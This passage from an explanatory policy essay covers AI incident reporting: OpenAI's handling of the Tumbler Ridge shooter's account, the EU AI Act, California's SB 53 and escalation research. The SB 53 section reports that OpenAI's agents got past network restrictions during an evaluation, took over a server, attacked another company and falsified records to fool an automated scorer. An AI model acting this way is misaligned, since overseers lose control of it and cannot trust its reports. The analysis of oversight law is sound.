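Telling someone outside the company might have helped later, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after the attacker's name had become public. By banning her without telling anyone, OpenAI lost track of a person who worried its own staff and gave nobody else a reason to look. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police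 (RCMP) after the attack.

### "Credible and imminent"

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company says the account did not meet it.

The employees who urged a report evidently found the danger credible. The managers were right, in a literal sense, that it was not imminent, since the attack came almost eight months later. But a person may take months to prepare an attack, and a test of imminence excludes the cases in which the police would have the most time to act.

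The criteria also seem to have depended heavily on whether a user discussed the target, means and timing of violence. Someone can easily intend violence without telling a chatbot these details, and O'Leary describes a later change that allows for such users.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the managers applied their own threshold correctly, because few people have seen the conversations. The company gave them to the RCMP after the shooting, but McIntyre reports that OpenAI's lawyers are trying to keep thousands of messages sealed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and the attacker's use of its products, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

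### How many users should a company report?

OpenAI cited the user's privacy as one reason for its decision. Soon after the attack, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) made a fuller case for a high threshold in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. If companies report people on slight grounds, he argues, some innocent people will face a police investigation or worse. Companies would also have to monitor their users' writing more closely, and the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but he would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

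Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers look at 20,000 accounts a year that a monitor has flagged for violence, and that 20 of those users will go on to attack someone. With a high threshold, the company reports 100 users to the police, including 5 of the 20. With a lower threshold, it reports 2,000, including 15 of the 20. The police then hear about 10 more future attackers, but also about 1,890 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 189 for each extra attacker.

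Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do with a name. Most of the 189 will suffer little if an officer checks some records and closes the file, but some may suffer a great deal if armed officers turn up at the door. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI too, and the province disputes the privacy argument in its complaint. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy in June 2025 allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. This is a good answer to the claim that privacy rules prevented a report, but it does not address Geist's worry about how a duty to report would affect everybody else.

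A better argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only part of the evidence. According to The Decoder, the attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. Knowledge was again distributed, because neither Roblox staff nor OpenAI staff could see both her games and her ChatGPT conversations. The police are among the few people who could combine such evidence, and a report that looks weak by itself may give them information they lack.

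British Columbia's premier, David Eby, objects to companies making this decision alone, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy. Geist's position is closer to Eby's than it first appears. Geist wants companies to publish their thresholds and the number of reports they make each year, which would at least replace the invented numbers above with real ones. If the thresholds prove too strict, he wants the government to help set a uniform standard.

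Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that British Columbia's complaint asserts a single phone call could have prevented the attack. A call could have done so, since the police would have had eight months to act, but unless they found something more, their only grounds for acting would have been a teenager's words to a chatbot.

### What OpenAI changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the attack. In the letter that followed, O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped the company make its criteria more flexible. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the automated systems flag violence.

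In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the present procedure. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, including how the user has behaved over time. If they see signs of serious harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of this threshold, but it has changed how much evidence it needs before it considers the threshold met.

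O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which would put it before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in use by January 2026, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones, and might have reported this one in time. The criteria may also have changed again after the attack, in which case an earlier review might have found nothing. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for such a review in March, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Any company that lowers its reporting threshold should review its old cases without being asked.

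OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not telling the police, and Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient". Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to the company's protocols earlier that month, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

On 18 November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits it faced over the shooting. Its lawyers argue that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is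 a licensed psychotherapist.

The precedent is the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, in which a therapist told the campus police about a patient's threat to kill a woman, but nobody told her. A court that extended the duty to warn to chatbots would therefore have to decide whom a company must warn as well as when. If the court refuses, companies will still decide for themselves whether to warn anyone, unless a legislature passes a law requiring it.

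### Oversight and incident reports in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some reports, but its rules depend first on what an AI system does. Many of these rules concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, requires providers to build or supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output correctly, override them, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

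Article 14 aims to make overseers aware of automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong output. It is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Article 14 does not require anyone to tell people outside the organisation what an overseer has seen.

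That duty is in Article 73. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, as soon as it has established that the system probably played a part. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets these outer limits:

| Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days after |
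| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after |

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not change the AI system in a way that could obscure the causes until it has informed the authorities. OpenAI's repairs of 6 July 2026, which erased every message on the agents' board, show why such a rule is useful, although Article 73 did not cover them.

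Much of this is not yet in effect. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). But the rules defining high-risk systems were also postponed, so Article 73 seems to have almost nothing to apply to before the end of 2027.

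Separate duties cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the amending law did not delay these duties, which include reporting for the largest models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A code of practice explains the duties in more detail, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with the code. The code calls for a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

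### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, the most computationally expensive models to train, and requires them to report a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and harm such as death or injury results
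- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through certain kinds of conduct by a model
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

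Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger over a manager's objection. Large developers must run an internal channel where these employees can make reports anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in a report. It may not retaliate against these employees for using the channel or for going to California's attorney general or a federal authority.

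The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another team who comes across something alarming may not qualify. The quarterly rule is also slow, since a report made just after one meeting could take three months to reach the directors. It is better suited to a lasting weakness, such as the unmonitored tests that two OpenAI employees warned executives about, than to an emergency, such as an agent running out of control on the internet.

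### Would either law have required a report?

We can test both laws on the Tumbler Ridge account and on OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Neither law required a report about the account in June 2025, because SB 53 was not yet law, the EU rules on serious incidents did not yet apply, and the user was in Canada. In the table, we therefore assume that both laws were fully in force and covered the place where each event happened.

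| Duty | Tumbler Ridge account | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system | No, for the same reason |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | No, because in June 2025 no harm had occurred | Probably |
| SB 53 | No, because it fits none of the four kinds of incident | Arguably |

After the attack in February 2026, the EU rules would have required a report only if ChatGPT had helped to cause the deaths. British Columbia alleges that it did, by reinforcing the attacker's violent thinking. But a report at that point would have come too late to prevent the attack.

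SB 53 would not have applied even after the attack. The shooting killed eight people and wounded at least 25, well short of the 50 that a catastrophic risk requires, and no model had done any of the things the Act lists. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, which mentions the police, covers only critical safety incidents, and a user's violent conversations do not qualify. The Act would probably not have protected the employees who wanted to call the police, because the danger they saw did not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

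The Hugging Face incident comes much closer to requiring a report. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, a break-in at another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July. Whether the rules apply is arguable, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on models before their release. OpenAI's framework covers models used internally only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting round oversight, but the July incident fits that condition fairly well.

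Deception is the only ground on which SB 53 might require a report, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions, took over an internal server and falsified some records. They did this during an evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking, not the deception of OpenAI, so the law's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. But METR found that the false records were meant for an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that fooling a scorer does not subvert a developer's controls. Whether the incident showed a "materially" greater catastrophic risk is also a matter of judgement, though a cautious company would report it.

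The deadline depends on when the company discovered the incident:

| If discovery was on | Because | A report was due by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders saw the message board and agents moving through the network | 12 July |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over the server | 20 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | 4 August |

Under the earliest date, the report would have been due during the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. But on 27 June the responders thought they were seeing an ordinary hacking test. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident, then analyse whether the law requires a report. If the responders dismiss an event as ordinary, nobody will reach the legal question. A reporting law therefore depends on the same people and the same information as the internal path.

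### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez and colleagues tested escalation rules more systematically. They reviewed AI laws and the reporting systems of fields such as public health and finance, considered 27 possible criteria, and arranged the ones they kept as eight questions in a flowchart. Four of the questions are whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the rules cover that type of incident, whether it is so dangerous that it should always trigger a response, like the theft of a model's weights, and whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents. The other four concern severity, spread across borders, irreversible harm abroad, and near misses.

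The flowchart has three possible outcomes: "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should have information or support, and "discard" if the incident needs no international response. Gomez and colleagues worked through the questions for ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point, and then varied the details to see when the outcome would change. Five incidents led to "escalate", two to "alert" and three to "discard".

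Tumbler Ridge was one of the three. It failed at the first question because the researchers treated AI as a means by which someone might have detected the danger, not as its cause. They could still have thought OpenAI was wrong to stay silent, since a case can need a call to the local police without needing an international response. But the case shows that SB 53 and the EU Act share a gap, because rules about harm that AI causes don't cover harm that an AI company only foresees.

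The researchers trace the failures they found to three layers, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Data, meaning what anyone is able to detect, and who has the information.
2. Definitions, meaning what counts as an incident and how to score its severity.
3. Triggers, meaning the thresholds at which somebody must act.

Harm that builds up slowly is hard to track at every layer. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI holds the data, and outsiders see only an occasional figure. Anthropic has measured a related problem, conversations that could seriously disempower the user, but its definition differs from OpenAI's, so nobody can combine the two sets of figures. At the last layer, hardly any single conversation is harmful enough to reach a reporting threshold.

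SB 53 makes this worse by counting deaths and damage from "a single incident", with no provision for adding up small harms. A deadline of 15 days from discovery is also of little use when a harm has no starting date.

Adding the harms together only partly solves the problem. Gomez and colleagues' flowchart groups incidents that share a root cause, and as a result both psychological harm and a flood of sexualised fake images led to "escalate". But that outcome required a severity of at least 4 out of 5, and the paper reports that neither case reached 4 in any single category when scored against numerical descriptions. The outcome therefore seems to depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

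Grouping also creates a problem with any harm that is always present in many countries, because it will always satisfy the questions about spread. A rule that counts such a harm will trigger constantly, and people will learn to ignore it, as nurses ignore a monitor that never stops sounding. But if the rule excludes the harm, it will never trigger for it.

The researchers propose watching for changes instead, as banks do with losses from fraud. A regulator would establish the usual rate of a harm and require a report when the rate passes a set limit. If the usual rate were 0.07% of weekly users and the limit 0.08%, a report would be due once about 70,000 more people a week were affected. Such a rule could catch changes like the rise in Anthropic's measure of disempowerment between late 2024 and late 2025.

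The proposal's weakness is that it treats the starting rate as normal. Half a million people a week could remain at risk for years without triggering anything, much as damage to the shuttle's seals came to seem acceptable because it had happened before. A regulator would also need an absolute limit and continuous data from the companies. Without that data, the companies would in effect choose their own starting rates.

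Some alternatives are simpler. EU rules already require banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause, and they use thresholds such as 100,000 affected customers, which is far easier to reach than $1 billion in damage. International health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. Deception by a model is now the only trigger in SB 53 that works this way. Gomez and colleagues would add others, such as a model giving real help with a biological weapon, because the developer can see that the model gave this help but may never learn what the user did next.

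### Outside auditors

Under all these rules, the company that has the information also decides whether it must report. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, and have the least reason to tell anyone. Outside auditors could check those decisions.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment comes from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

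An auditor would be most useful on the cases a company closed without telling anyone, because reports to the authorities never include them. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could take 100 accounts that reviewers had considered referring to the police, judge each one without knowing what the managers decided, and compare the results. A similar exercise with security alerts would show how often responders clear alerts they should have escalated. These audits would protect the public only if the auditor were free to take a serious disagreement to someone outside the company.
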